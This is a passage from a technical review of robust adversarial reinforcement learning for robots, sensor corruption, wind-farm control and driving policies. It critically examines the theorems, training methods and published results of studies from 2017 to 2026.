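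Pinto and colleagues also give an informal reason to expect robustness, based on conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose a policy scores 10, 40, 60, 80 and 90 in five simulators with different friction. Its mean score is 56, but the average of the worst two is 25. The adversary looks for damaging pushes, which gives the defender bad episodes to learn from, and they suggest that raising the force limit corresponds to averaging over a smaller share of the worst outcomes. This is only an analogy, because the adversary's forces do not come from a known distribution of simulators, so a given force limit cannot be matched to a specific share.

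### The 2017 results

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with their method and 50 with TRPO alone, each from a different random seed. They first tested the policies without any disturbance. On the half-cheetah, swimmer, hopper and walker, the average adversarially trained policy scored higher. The best policy from each method gives a more mixed picture:

| Task | TRPO alone | With adversary | Difference |
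|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

The abstract's claim that the method beats ordinary training "even in the absence of the adversary" therefore holds for the average run on those four robots, but it holds for the best run on only two of them. On the hopper and swimmer, the benefit seems to be that fewer runs fail. That is useful because, on a task like the walker, only a small fraction of ordinary runs produce a stable gait. But a designer who does 50 training runs and keeps the best one would gain nothing on the hopper.

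The researchers also tested robustness in two ways. First, they froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies scored higher than the ordinary ones, although the paper shows this only in plots. Second, they changed the robot's mass, the floor's friction, or both. When friction changed, scores fell sharply for the ordinary policies and less for the adversarially trained ones.

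The new adversary gives the closer estimate of worst-case return, though the estimate is still optimistic. This adversary pushes the same body parts as the one used in training, so the test stays inside the threat set. The mass and friction tests go outside that set, and their results support the hypothesis that resistance to pushes carries over to modelling errors, at least for the values tested.

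The adversary learned to do more than push at random. When the cart was still and the pole already tilted, the adversary pushed to increase the tilt. When the hopper was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against its motion, and when the hopper's foot was on the ground, it pushed upwards to reduce friction. These pushes make physical sense, but they do not show how close the adversary came to a best response.

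### An adversary that takes over the controls

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues chose a threat set for which part of the theory could survive. Their adversary has no forces of its own and instead interferes with the defender's action. A number α between 0 and 1 sets its influence, in one of two ways:

- In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action b replaces the defender's action a with probability α.
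- In the noisy version, the robot always executes the blend (1 − α)a + αb.

They compare the probabilistic version to a sudden shove and the noisy version to a constant force, such as extra weight.

The probabilistic version has a simple structure. For a given state and a guess of the value of continuing, let q(a) be the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows. The one-round game then has the payoff

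(1 − α) q(a) + α q(b)

No term depends on both actions, so whatever the other player does, the defender should choose the action with the highest q and the adversary the action with the lowest. The equilibrium therefore doesn't require a network that can randomise, which removes one of the obstacles that matching pennies illustrated.

The noisy version does not have this property. Tessler and colleagues give an example with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. When α is 0.1 and the defender always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the robot executes 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. If the defender instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², where b is the adversary's action, so it is at least 0.81. A defender that cannot randomise therefore loses about a fifth of the value of the game.

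The probabilistic structure also simplifies soft policy iteration, the algorithm described for finite games, in which the defender plays a best response and the adversary takes partial steps of size η. Improving the adversary normally requires solving a one-round game in each state. Here it only requires finding the action with the lowest q, which is also the action a gradient points to. The convergence theorem covers continuous actions, but only finitely many states.

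The structure protects the defender as well. In matching pennies, a best response to an equilibrium adversary can be fully exploitable. In the probabilistic game, a defender μ that is optimal against the current adversary always chooses the action with the highest q, computed from the current value v. Looking one step ahead with μ against the worst adversary therefore gives the same result as Shapley's operator: T_μ v = Tv. Suppose v is above the equilibrium value v⋆ by at most ε in every state. Then Tv is at least v⋆, which is at least v − ε. Repeating the lookahead adds up the discounted losses and gives

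W(μ) ≥ v⋆ − ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the defender's worst-case return is within 1 of the best possible. So in this game, if the value converges, the final defender is robust, which is not true in general.

### Where the proof stops

For robots, Tessler and colleagues replaced the exact steps with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). This method trains one network to output a single action for each state and a second network, the critic, to estimate the return. The defender takes N gradient steps to raise the critic's estimate, then the adversary takes one step to lower it.

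The convergence proof starts with a defender that is a best response to the adversary, so looking one step ahead with the best defender action leaves the current value unchanged. The adversary's improvement can then only lower that value. A defender trained for N gradient steps is generally not a best response, so the lookahead can raise the value, and the rest of the proof no longer follows.

The adversary's partial step also changes. Suppose the current adversary pushes left and the improved one pushes right. A step with η = 0.1 should produce an adversary that pushes right a tenth of the time. A network with one output per state cannot do that, and a gradient step on its weights might produce a slightly weaker push to the left. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot ensure convergence with neural networks and describe the deep version as a heuristic. For the noisy version,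 the search also covers only deterministic policies, which may not include the optimal one.

The tuning experiments used the hopper, with five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four values of N from 2 to 20, and three ways of adding exploration noise. Each setting had five seeds, and each final policy ran for 100 episodes. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. Experiments on the other robots then used α = 0.1, with ten defender steps per adversary step in the probabilistic version and one in the noisy version.

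On most robots, both versions beat ordinary DDPG when nothing changed, when the mass changed, and when random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones. The main tests did not include a learned adversary. On the pole task, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on the hopper did not suit the pole task, or that the adversary was too strong for the defender to learn to balance the pole.

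A further experiment gave most of the training steps to the adversary, which brings the method closer to the double loop. The max-min and min-max are equal in the probabilistic game, so the same result was expected, but performance fell. One possible explanation is that the total number of steps was kept fixed, so the defender trained less. If a ratio of 10:1 becomes 1:10, the defender's share of the steps falls from 91% to 9%. The result is also weak evidence about the double loop's guarantee, which concerns the worst-case return and assumes that the adversary reaches a best response.

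Another experiment trained the defender for the robust objective on data collected without the adversary's interference. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, so its gain came mostly from the changed objective rather than from being disturbed during training. The probabilistic version needed both the objective and the interference.

The adversary can also apply a narrower set of disturbances than in the 2017 method, because it can command only what the robot's own motors can do. Kamalaruban and colleagues note that the noisy version cannot represent the external forces used by Pinto and colleagues. For example, it excludes a push on the torso that no combination of joint torques can reproduce.

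### Distributions over policies and populations of adversaries

In 2020, Kamalaruban and colleagues tried to avoid false stopping points by letting each player choose a probability distribution over network weights. The expected return is linear in each player's distribution, even if it is irregular in the weights themselves. The game then resembles matching pennies with randomisation, except that each possible setting of the weights is a separate strategy.

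Nobody can store such a distribution for a large network, so the method samples from it approximately with the noisy gradient steps described earlier (Langevin dynamics). The noise makes the weights change randomly, but they spend more time at values that work well for the player. Each player takes up to 15 noisy steps per round and keeps a running average of the weights it visits.

The practical algorithm differs from this description in two ways. It returns one averaged set of weights per player, although the equilibrium may require a distribution. It also multiplies the noise by 0.99995 each round. The noise halves about every 13,900 rounds and is below 1% of its starting size after 100,000 rounds, so later training is close to ordinary gradient training. In the squared-action example, the single deterministic policy that remains could still guarantee at most 0.64.

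The experiments used the noisy version with a blend of 0.1 on eight MuJoCo tasks, with 500,000 time steps and five seeds. When mass and friction changed, the sampling method generally beat plain gradient training and Extra-Adam, a look-ahead variant. It also succeeded on the pole task where the 2019 method had failed. But Kamalaruban and colleagues chose the best of 24 exploration settings for their method and the best of 6 for each competitor. With five seeds per setting, the larger search alone could produce part of the advantage.

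In a control experiment with no adversary, a single-player learner with Langevin noise matched or beat the two-player methods without noise. If noise alone gives this much robustness to changed mass and friction, success in such tests is weak evidence that the robustness comes from solving the game.

Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) train the defender against a population of adversaries to address a different weakness, that it can adapt too closely to one opponent. In matching pennies, if half the population always plays heads and the other half always plays tails, the defender can't profit by favouring one side. But it still has no reason to randomise, just as it has none against a half-and-half adversary.

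A policy with a high average score against a population of adversaries can still have a poor worst case. Suppose one policy scores 90, 90 and 0 against three adversaries and another scores 50 against each. Uniform sampling favours the first policy because it averages 60, although its worst score is 0. Weighting the adversaries by how much damage they do, as the anytime version of double oracle does when it solves for the best mixture, would match the worst case better. Even then, the bound would cover only the adversaries in the population until training adds a new best response.

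### Weaker adversaries early in training

A strong adversary can stop the defender from learning, so some methods start with a weak one. CAT, a 2022 method, raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule. In one later comparison, the increase ran from 20% to 80% of the way through training. QARL, which Reddi and colleagues published in 2024, instead controls how rational the adversary is. It uses a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a temperature sets how often they err.

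Lowering the temperature makes a player that chooses by softmax pick the better action more often. If one push is worth 0.01 more to the adversary than another, such a player picks the better push 55% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.001. These are the average initial and target temperatures implied by the settings used for QARL in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, the paper that introduces a method called RACER.

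A curriculum of this kind changes the game during training but ends close to the original game. If the game were finite and solved exactly, the result would be near the original game's equilibrium. With neural networks, starting with a weaker adversary may lead training to a better region of parameter space, but no theorem shows that it does, and the defender's worst-case return can still fall as the adversary gets stronger.

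*UACER*, from December 2025, keeps QARL's curriculum but changes the critics. The defender's returns change when the adversary does, which can make a single critic's estimates erratic. UACER therefore trains K critics for each player and combines their estimates, adjusting for how much they disagree. The adjustment allows optimistic estimates early in training, to encourage exploration, and becomes more conservative later.

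Averaging critics helps most when their errors differ. With ten independent critics, the standard deviation of the average error is 32% of a single critic's. If the errors of each pair of critics have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when they learn from the same data, it is 74%. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the critics share. For example, if the adversary has missed a damaging push, all K critics estimate the return against the wrong opponent. In the error bound for finite games, an ensemble can therefore reduce the value error from noisy estimation, but not the error from an undertrained adversary.

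### When the worst push teaches nothing

The RACER paper, from September 2026, examines how an unrestricted adversary affects the training data by sampling states from 50,000 training steps of a walker learning to run. With this adversary, many of the sampled states have a low torso, poor posture and almost no forward speed, which means the robot spends much of its training on or near the ground.

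The defender learns little from such states, because almost anything a fallen robot does earns the same low reward. If the adversary knocks the robot down 50 steps into a 500-step episode and the robot cannot get up, 90% of the episode's data describes a robot lying on the floor. An exact algorithm would not have this problem, since it computes the value of every action in every state. A learner that relies on samples has to visit the states a good policy would visit, which is similar to the coverage required by the gradient theorems for finite games. Training the adversary closer to a best response gives a better estimate of the worst case, but it can also deprive the defender of the experience it needs to improve its worst-case performance.

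RACER deals with this by changing the adversary's reward to

r_a = −(r_p + R(s))

where r_p is the defender's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to failing. For the walker, R grows when the torso drops below a height of 1.2 or leans away from upright. The adversary now pays a penalty when the robot is about to fall, so it has a reason to ease off.

The two rewards add up to −R(s), so the game is no longer zero-sum. The defender still maximises r_p, but the adversary minimises r_p + R(s). Giving the defender r_p + R(s) would make the game zero-sum again, but it would also reward the robot for nearly falling. Training also adjusts the weights in R, so the adversary's objective changes while both players learn.

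A made-up example shows the harm this can do. A robot can use a fast or careful gait, and the adversary can choose no push, a light push or a hard push, all within its force limit.

| Push | Fast gait: reward | Fast gait: risk | Careful gait: reward | Careful gait: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Light | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hard | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A zero-sum adversary responds to the fast gait with a hard push, which reduces the robot's reward to 0. The careful gait guarantees 0.5, so it is the robust choice. RACER's adversary minimizes reward plus risk, which for the fast gait is 1.0 with no push, 0.7 with a light push and 1.5 with a hard one. It chooses the light push, against which the fast gait earns 0.6 and the careful gait 0.5. The fast gait and the light push form an equilibrium of RACER's game because neither player gains by changing alone, but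 a hard push would still knock the robot over.

RACER therefore makes training more stable by departing from the zero-sum game that the theorems describe. This may still be worthwhile, because a defender that learns nothing from hard pushes is not robust either. A lower force limit would also protect the defender and keep the game zero-sum, but the guarantee would cover a smaller set of threats. The RACER experiments use both methods, capping the force in the most sensitive tasks to prevent collapse.

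In a comparison on the running walker, an adversary that eased off in risky states led to higher and steadier returns than one that ignored risk, and one that attacked harder in risky states did worst. The distribution of states also improved, but partly because the adversary is penalized for low height and poor posture, the same quantities the plot shows. The risk measure also oddly counts a walker speed above 2 as risky, although the task is to run, so the adversary benefits from slowing a fast robot both by lowering its reward and by reducing the measured risk.

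RACER's other change is a penalty on disagreement between its two critics. The underlying learning method, soft actor-critic (SAC), uses the lower of the critics' estimates to avoid overestimating returns. If the critics make independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10, the lower estimate is on average 5.6 too low.

The published formula suggests that this penalty has very little effect. Both critics already learn from the same target, which brings their estimates closer together. If the estimates differ by d, the ordinary loss is at least d²/2. The penalty is λd²/(4S), where S is the typical size of the estimates. With the chosen λ of 0.0001, and if S is 10, the penalty is 0.0005% of d²/2.

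Yet the paper reports large differences. The walker's average score under changed mass and friction is 213.6 with no penalty, 263.5 with λ = 0.0001, 205.2 with λ = 0.001 and 216.2 with λ = 0.01. The standard deviation over five seeds is about 50 in each case. The score rises, falls and rises again as the penalty grows, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the critics.

### Testing against a new adversary

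Most of the robustness results above come from tests with fixed changes in mass, friction or similar properties. Tessler and colleagues used both fixed changes and random actions in their main tests, and the robustness curves in *UACER* average the return over changed physical properties. Kamalaruban and colleagues used fixed changes in their main tests and adversarial disturbances in an appendix. Tests with fixed changes are useful to a designer who expects a heavier robot or a slippery floor, but they do not measure the worst-case return, because that would require searching for the disturbance that lowers each policy's return most.

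The RACER paper repeats the stronger test from 2017. It freezes each trained defender, trains an adversary against it, and reports the return over five seeds, with standard deviations:

| Method | Walker, running | Hopper, standing | Cheetah, running | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Langevin sampling | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
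| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but the ranges overlap with those of the next-best method. Its lead is about 1.4 standard errors on the walker, 0.8 on the cheetah and 0.4 on the hopper, so five seeds are too few to establish a difference on any of these three tasks. On the pole task, the scores near 500 are at the ceiling, and the adversary's maximum force is 0.005, compared with 1.0 on the other tasks.

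The 2017 method still performs surprisingly well. It scores slightly higher than QARL on the walker and the hopper and lower on the cheetah and the pole, but all four differences are well within the spread between runs. The remedies developed in the seven years between the two methods therefore made no clear difference on this measure. The results for Langevin sampling and CAT are harder to interpret because, in these experiments, both trained against an adversary that shared the defender's action space, whereas the other methods trained against external forces.

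The comparison reports ordinary SAC only without an adversary in the test, at 261 on the walker and 275 on the cheetah. A researcher could freeze an SAC policy and train an adversary against it, as Pinto and colleagues did with their TRPO policies. Without that result, the table does not show whether training against any of these adversaries raised the worst-case return above that of ordinary training, or whether the new adversaries were too weak to do much damage.

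## Corrupted sensors and disturbances linked over time

The adversaries in the previous section push a robot or interfere with its motors, but the defender still sees the true state. Other adversaries corrupt the sensors instead. For example, a car may steer into a wall if its satellite navigation is two metres off. The theorems for Markov games assume that both players see the state, so they do not apply directly here.

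### A game with no policy that is best everywhere

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each true state s, the adversary reports a state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), such as all readings within a fixed error of the true ones. The defender chooses its action based on the reported state, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state.

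Only the policy-evaluation half of Hoffman and Karp's method still works when the adversary corrupts the defender's observations. Once the defender's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which its action is the state it reports. The one-step update that assumes the most damaging report is a contraction, so repeating it converges to the defender's exact worst-case return from every state.

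The improvement step no longer works when the adversary can corrupt the defender's sensors. In an ordinary Markov game, the defender can solve the one-round game in each state separately. With corrupted sensors, the action probabilities it chooses for a reported state apply in every true state that the adversary can disguise as that one, so a change that helps in one true state can hurt in another.

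The 2020 paper demonstrates the consequence with an example that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The defender earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can report any state, and the discount factor is 0.99. The transitions printed in the paper are inconsistent with its values, but the rules given here reproduce those values. The table gives worst-case returns for policies without memory.

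| Defender's policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.95 | 59.3 | 70.3 | 65.3 |

The policy in the first row earns 100 from every state when the sensors are accurate. It earns nothing under attack because the adversary reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise, so the defender always chooses the wrong action.

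Always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3, so a policy that is best in every state must also earn 100 from both. To do that, it must stay whatever the adversary reports, but then it earns 0 from state 1, where a coin flip earns 50. So no memoryless policy is optimal in every state. The last two rows, which extend the paper's example, show that raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.95 increases earnings from states 2 and 3 but reduces them from state 1.

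If the distribution of starting states is fixed, each policy has a single worst-case return, and in a finite problem some memoryless policy maximises it. But the best policy depends on where the machine starts. There may be no policy that is best from every state, so an algorithm cannot be relied on to reach one by repeatedly improving the worst case from every state.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an attack can reduce the return. The loss is at most 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest reward, times the largest change in action probabilities that a false report can cause. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound guarantees a loss below 1 only if that change is below about 0.00005. This is too loose to certify a neural network, but it motivates a smoothness penalty, which discourages the policy from acting differently on similar readings. A policy that loses little under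 attack can still have a low worst-case return. The coin-flip policy, for example, ignores its sensors, so it earns only 50 with or without an adversary.

### Memory and learned sensor attacks

A defender with memory can sometimes work out the true state even when its sensors are corrupted. In the three-state game, each action has a deterministic effect, so a defender that knows its starting state can keep track of the true state from its own actions. If it starts in state 1, it can move on once and then stay forever, earning 100 whatever the adversary reports.

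In general, a defender facing a fixed sensor adversary has to solve a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best action can depend on all past observations and actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* and illustrate it in a small grid with a target and several traps. An adversary that can shift the reported position by one cell repeatedly drives the defender into a trap, even though the defender's policy is optimal with accurate sensors and is stored exactly in a table, with no approximation error. A controller with eight memory states almost eliminates the effect of the same adversary.

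The adversary sees the true state, so it can use standard reinforcement learning against a fixed memoryless defender. The defender's best response is much harder to compute, and exact solvers can handle only small problems.

The 2021 paper's method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), approximates both steps with neural networks. The adversary's network chooses an error for each sensor, and the algorithm clips it to the permitted range. The players take turns, each getting one round of updates with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. The theory describes the problem each player faces when the other is fixed, but no theorem covers the alternation. One round of updates may leave either player far from a best response.

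Zhang and colleagues tested the trained policies against hundreds of adversaries, covering six kinds of attack. For each method, the table takes the agent with median robustness out of 21 and gives its lowest average reward under any attack.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
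| PPO with smoothness penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory helps little without an adversary in training, and it lowers the score on the half-cheetah. Combining all three techniques works best on every robot, though its 20-point lead on the walker is negligible given a spread of about 900 points between episodes. According to the paper's text, ATLA without memory beats the smoothness penalty on the hopper and the walker, but the paper's results show the reverse.

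The learned adversary also showed that earlier tests had overestimated robustness. The strongest previous attack reduced the ordinary ant policy's reward from 5,687 to 268, while the learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk in the wrong direction.

### One value estimate for both players

Alternation is expensive because each player needs its own episodes. It is also hard to combine with off-policy learning, which saves data by reusing episodes from earlier policies, because the adversary has to learn about a defender that keeps changing. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoid training the adversary by reinforcement learning at all. Since the players' rewards are opposite, the best adversary's value function against a fixed defender is the defender's worst-case value function with the sign reversed.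 One critic can therefore serve both players, an idea the paper calls symmetric policy evaluation. Training repeats three steps:

1. Use the defender's critic to find false readings that would lead it to low-value actions.
2. Update the critic on the assumption that the next reading will come from this adversary.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the defender.

The adversary does not have to pick the single worst reading. It pays a penalty for departing from a reference distribution p, which is uniform over the permitted readings. In the version called VALT-SOFT, the probability of reporting s̃ in true state s is proportional to

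p(s̃ | s) exp(−V(s, s̃)/α)

where V(s, s̃) is the value of acting on the reading s̃ when the true state is s. A small α concentrates the probability on the most damaging readings. A second version, VALT-EPS, gives extra probability to the worst reading that a gradient search can find and spreads the rest evenly.

Nakanishi and colleagues assume that p gives positive probability to every reading the adversary may use, and that the penalty is smooth and convex. Under these assumptions, they prove that the worst-case evaluation of a fixed defender is a contraction in both versions. Their improvement theorem also requires bounded values and holds the adversary fixed, so it guarantees improvement only against that adversary.

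Even that theorem assumes that a single new policy solves the improvement problem in every true state, which may be impossible when several states can produce the same reading. Suppose the adversary in the three-state game always reports state 1, and a memoryless defender stays with probability 0.95. Any increase in that probability lowers the return from state 1, and any decrease lowers the return from state 2.

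The next table shows the lowest average reward across all attacks tested for each method based on soft actor-critic (SAC). The method in the third row trains a separate adversary with PPO.

| Training method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| SAC with separate adversary | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
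| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

The shared critic does much better than a separate adversary on three of the four robots and needs far less data. The new methods used between 0.5 and 3 million steps, depending on the robot. Training the separate adversary added 5 million steps on the three smaller robots and 10 million on the ant.

The comparison with simpler methods is less clear. On the hopper, ordinary SAC was almost as robust, and on the walker the smoothness penalty alone had the highest score. PPO with a smoothness penalty reached 3,196 on the ant, more than either new method, although it used 10 million steps. Robust training also greatly reduced performance without an attack on the half-cheetah, where VALT-EPS scored 6,027 and ordinary SAC scored 10,985.

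If a shared critic overestimates the value of acting on some false reading, the adversary will not choose that reading, and the defender will not learn to withstand it. A separate adversary could discover such an attack by trial and error.

### Disturbances that cannot jump

The sensor adversaries described so far can change their error completely from one step to the next. Real disturbances rarely do this. Wind that blows hard from the left, for example, usually keeps doing so for a while. Training against unrealistic reversals can make a policy too cautious, as did training against the rectangular adversary that changed the floor's friction between patches.

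Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If p_t is the disturbance at step t, the adversary must satisfy

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

The same definition covers errors in sensor readings and interference with the defender's actions. In most of the experiments, ε̄ is ε/5, so a disturbance takes at least ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the limit on change between steps has no effect.

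The previous disturbance affects what the adversary can do next, so it becomes part of the game's state. The defender does not see it directly and has to infer it from past observations, which makes the game partially observed. An equilibrium still exists if the numbers of steps, observations and actions are finite and both players can remember and randomise.

Every linked disturbance is also permitted under the first limit alone, so removing the second limit cannot make a perfect adversary less damaging. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked a policy trained with an earlier robust method, the learned adversary did less damage as they loosened the second limit. The less restricted adversaries had therefore missed more damaging attacks that were available to them, and the policy's reward under the attacks they found overstated its worst-case return. The second limit probably made the adversary's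 search easier.

### A growing population of policies

GRAD, the training method that Liang and colleagues propose, stores a list of past policies for each player. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the average return for every pairing of a stored defender with a stored adversary, and enter the results in a table.
2. Solve this table as a one-round game, which gives an equilibrium mixture of stored policies for each player.
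3. Train a new defender against adversaries drawn from their mixture, train a new adversary against defenders drawn from theirs, and add both to the lists.

This method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the version of double oracle that learns best responses by reinforcement learning. In a finite game, double oracle eventually runs out of new strategies to add. It stops only when neither player's best response does better than the strategies already on that player's list, so the final mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

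Liang and colleagues extend this argument to approximate best responses. If each response comes within ε/4 of the best possible return and the measured exploitability, summed over both players, is below ε/2, then the true total is below ε. Here ε is an error in return, not a limit on disturbances. Their proof assumes a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions, and counting the policies also requires finitely many observations. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies with memory. The proof does not cover the robots in the experiments, which have continuous observations and actions.

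The defender's worst-case return can fall before double oracle converges. Suppose a robot has a cautious controller and a fast one, and its sensors can be accurate, noisy or biased.

| Controller | Accurate | Noisy | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fast | 9 | 6 | 0 |

If the lists start with the cautious controller and accurate sensors, the defender's worst-case return is 3. The fast controller is the best response to accurate sensors, and noise is the best response to the cautious controller, so the algorithm adds both. In the resulting two-by-two game, the fast controller does better against both accurate sensors and noise, so the defender always uses it. The defender's worst-case return then drops to 0, because bias is not yet on the adversary's list. The next round adds bias, and the defender uses the fast controller one time in seven, which guarantees a return of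 about 3.43.

The anytime variant by McAleer and colleagues avoids the drop here because it chooses the defender's mixture against all three kinds of reading, so the defender reaches 3.43 as soon as the fast controller joins its list. GRAD instead solves the table of stored policies, so its defender's worst-case return may fall between rounds.

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD by training adversaries from scratch against the finished policies of five simulated robots. Under linked sensor attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest competing method's. Under attacks on the humanoid's actions, its lead was 17% without the second limit and 40% with it.

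The methods compared with GRAD in the sensor tests included alternating training against attacks linked over time, so training against such attacks does not by itself explain GRAD's advantage. But GRAD also trained for longer, with 10 or 20 million steps depending on the robot, compared with 2 or 10 million for the alternating methods. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the advantage comes from keeping a population.

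### A plateau in a wind farm

Each turbine in a wind farm leaves a wake of slower air that affects the turbines behind it. Turning an upstream turbine slightly away from the wind can steer its wake past the next turbine and raise the farm's total power. A controller that receives false readings may turn the turbine the wrong way. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained controllers for two simulated turbines against an adversary that alters the readings for wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power.

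The controller's reward is the farm's true power relative to a baseline without wake steering, and the adversary's reward is the negative of this. The adversary can change the wind direction reading by up to 10 degrees, for example, but only by a tenth of the maximum error at each ten-second step, so its disturbances are linked over time. The controller sees the current readings and the ten before them. The study compared three training schemes:

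- In the arms race, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary, and the next adversary trains only against that controller.
- In "synthetic self-play", each new controller trains against all earlier adversaries, drawn with equal probability, and against ordinary sensor noise.
- In self-play, the controller and the adversary train at the same time.

Quick and colleagues then ran every controller against every adversary from the same scheme and put the results in a cross-play table. The arms race table shows forgetting, since the sixth controller could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise and the ninth did poorly with accurate sensors. Few controllers beat the baseline against a wide range of adversaries, and adversaries consistently dominated the controllers from the same iteration.

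A final cross-play table compared the best controllers and adversaries from each scheme and a controller trained on ordinary noise. The selected arms-race controller, the seventh, produced at least 7.9% more power than the baseline against every adversary in the table. The controller trained on ordinary noise lost 39% in its worst match.

The 7.9% is the selected controller's lowest result against a few existing adversaries. It is not a worst-case guarantee, because an adversary trained specifically to defeat that controller could lower it further. The researchers also chose the controller for its high average against the adversaries they had trained, which favours lucky results. They warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, so the study does not establish that an arms race is the best scheme in general.

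In self-play, the controller's reward against its current adversary levelled off, with the adversary dominating. Quick and colleagues read this as apparent convergence. An equilibrium that favours the adversary would produce such a plateau, but so could a controller that has stopped learning, or two policies that keep changing without altering the score.

By the saddle-point inequality, no controller can earn more against an equilibrium adversary than that adversary's equilibrium partner does, so we can test whether the self-play plateau was an equilibrium. Against the sixth self-play adversary, the strongest from that scheme, the seventh arms-race controller produced 15.76% more power than the baseline. A controller dominated by its adversary does far worse than this. The self-play controller was therefore not playing a best response, even though it had the same sensor history and network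 size as the arms-race controller, and the plateau was not an equilibrium.

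## Self-driving policies trained against generated traffic

A self-driving car has to cope with other drivers as well as wind and faulty sensors. Recorded traffic contains few dangerous manoeuvres, such as abrupt cut-ins, so a policy trained only on recordings gets little practice at handling them. An adversary that steers a nearby vehicle can generate more. But an unrestrained adversary can keep driving into the car, and the policy learns little from collisions it cannot avoid. The threat set should therefore contain traffic that is hostile but plausible.

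*CAT* (Zhang and Li, 2023) uses closed-loop adversarial training, which is unrelated to the robot curriculum of the same name. The method takes a recording of real traffic and gives one vehicle a new path that is likely to hit the car driven by the current policy. The adversary aims only to cause collisions, so the game is not zero-sum. *VCAT* (2024) starts with a zero-sum Markov game but relaxes the zero-sum requirement, citing the complexity of traffic interactions.

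*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* again treats training as a zero-sum game. Its method, ADV-0, trains a traffic generator to lower the driving policy's own return, with a penalty for departing from natural traffic. The paper gives two theorems, one about convergence to an equilibrium and one about the policy's return in real traffic.

The experiments use the MetaDrive simulator and nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded urban traffic. The defender sets the steering, throttle and brake ten times per second. It earns reward for progress along its route, a small bonus for speed, and 10 for arriving. It loses 10 for colliding or leaving the road. The adversary controls one other vehicle and chooses that vehicle's whole path before the episode begins.

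### An adversary tied to natural traffic

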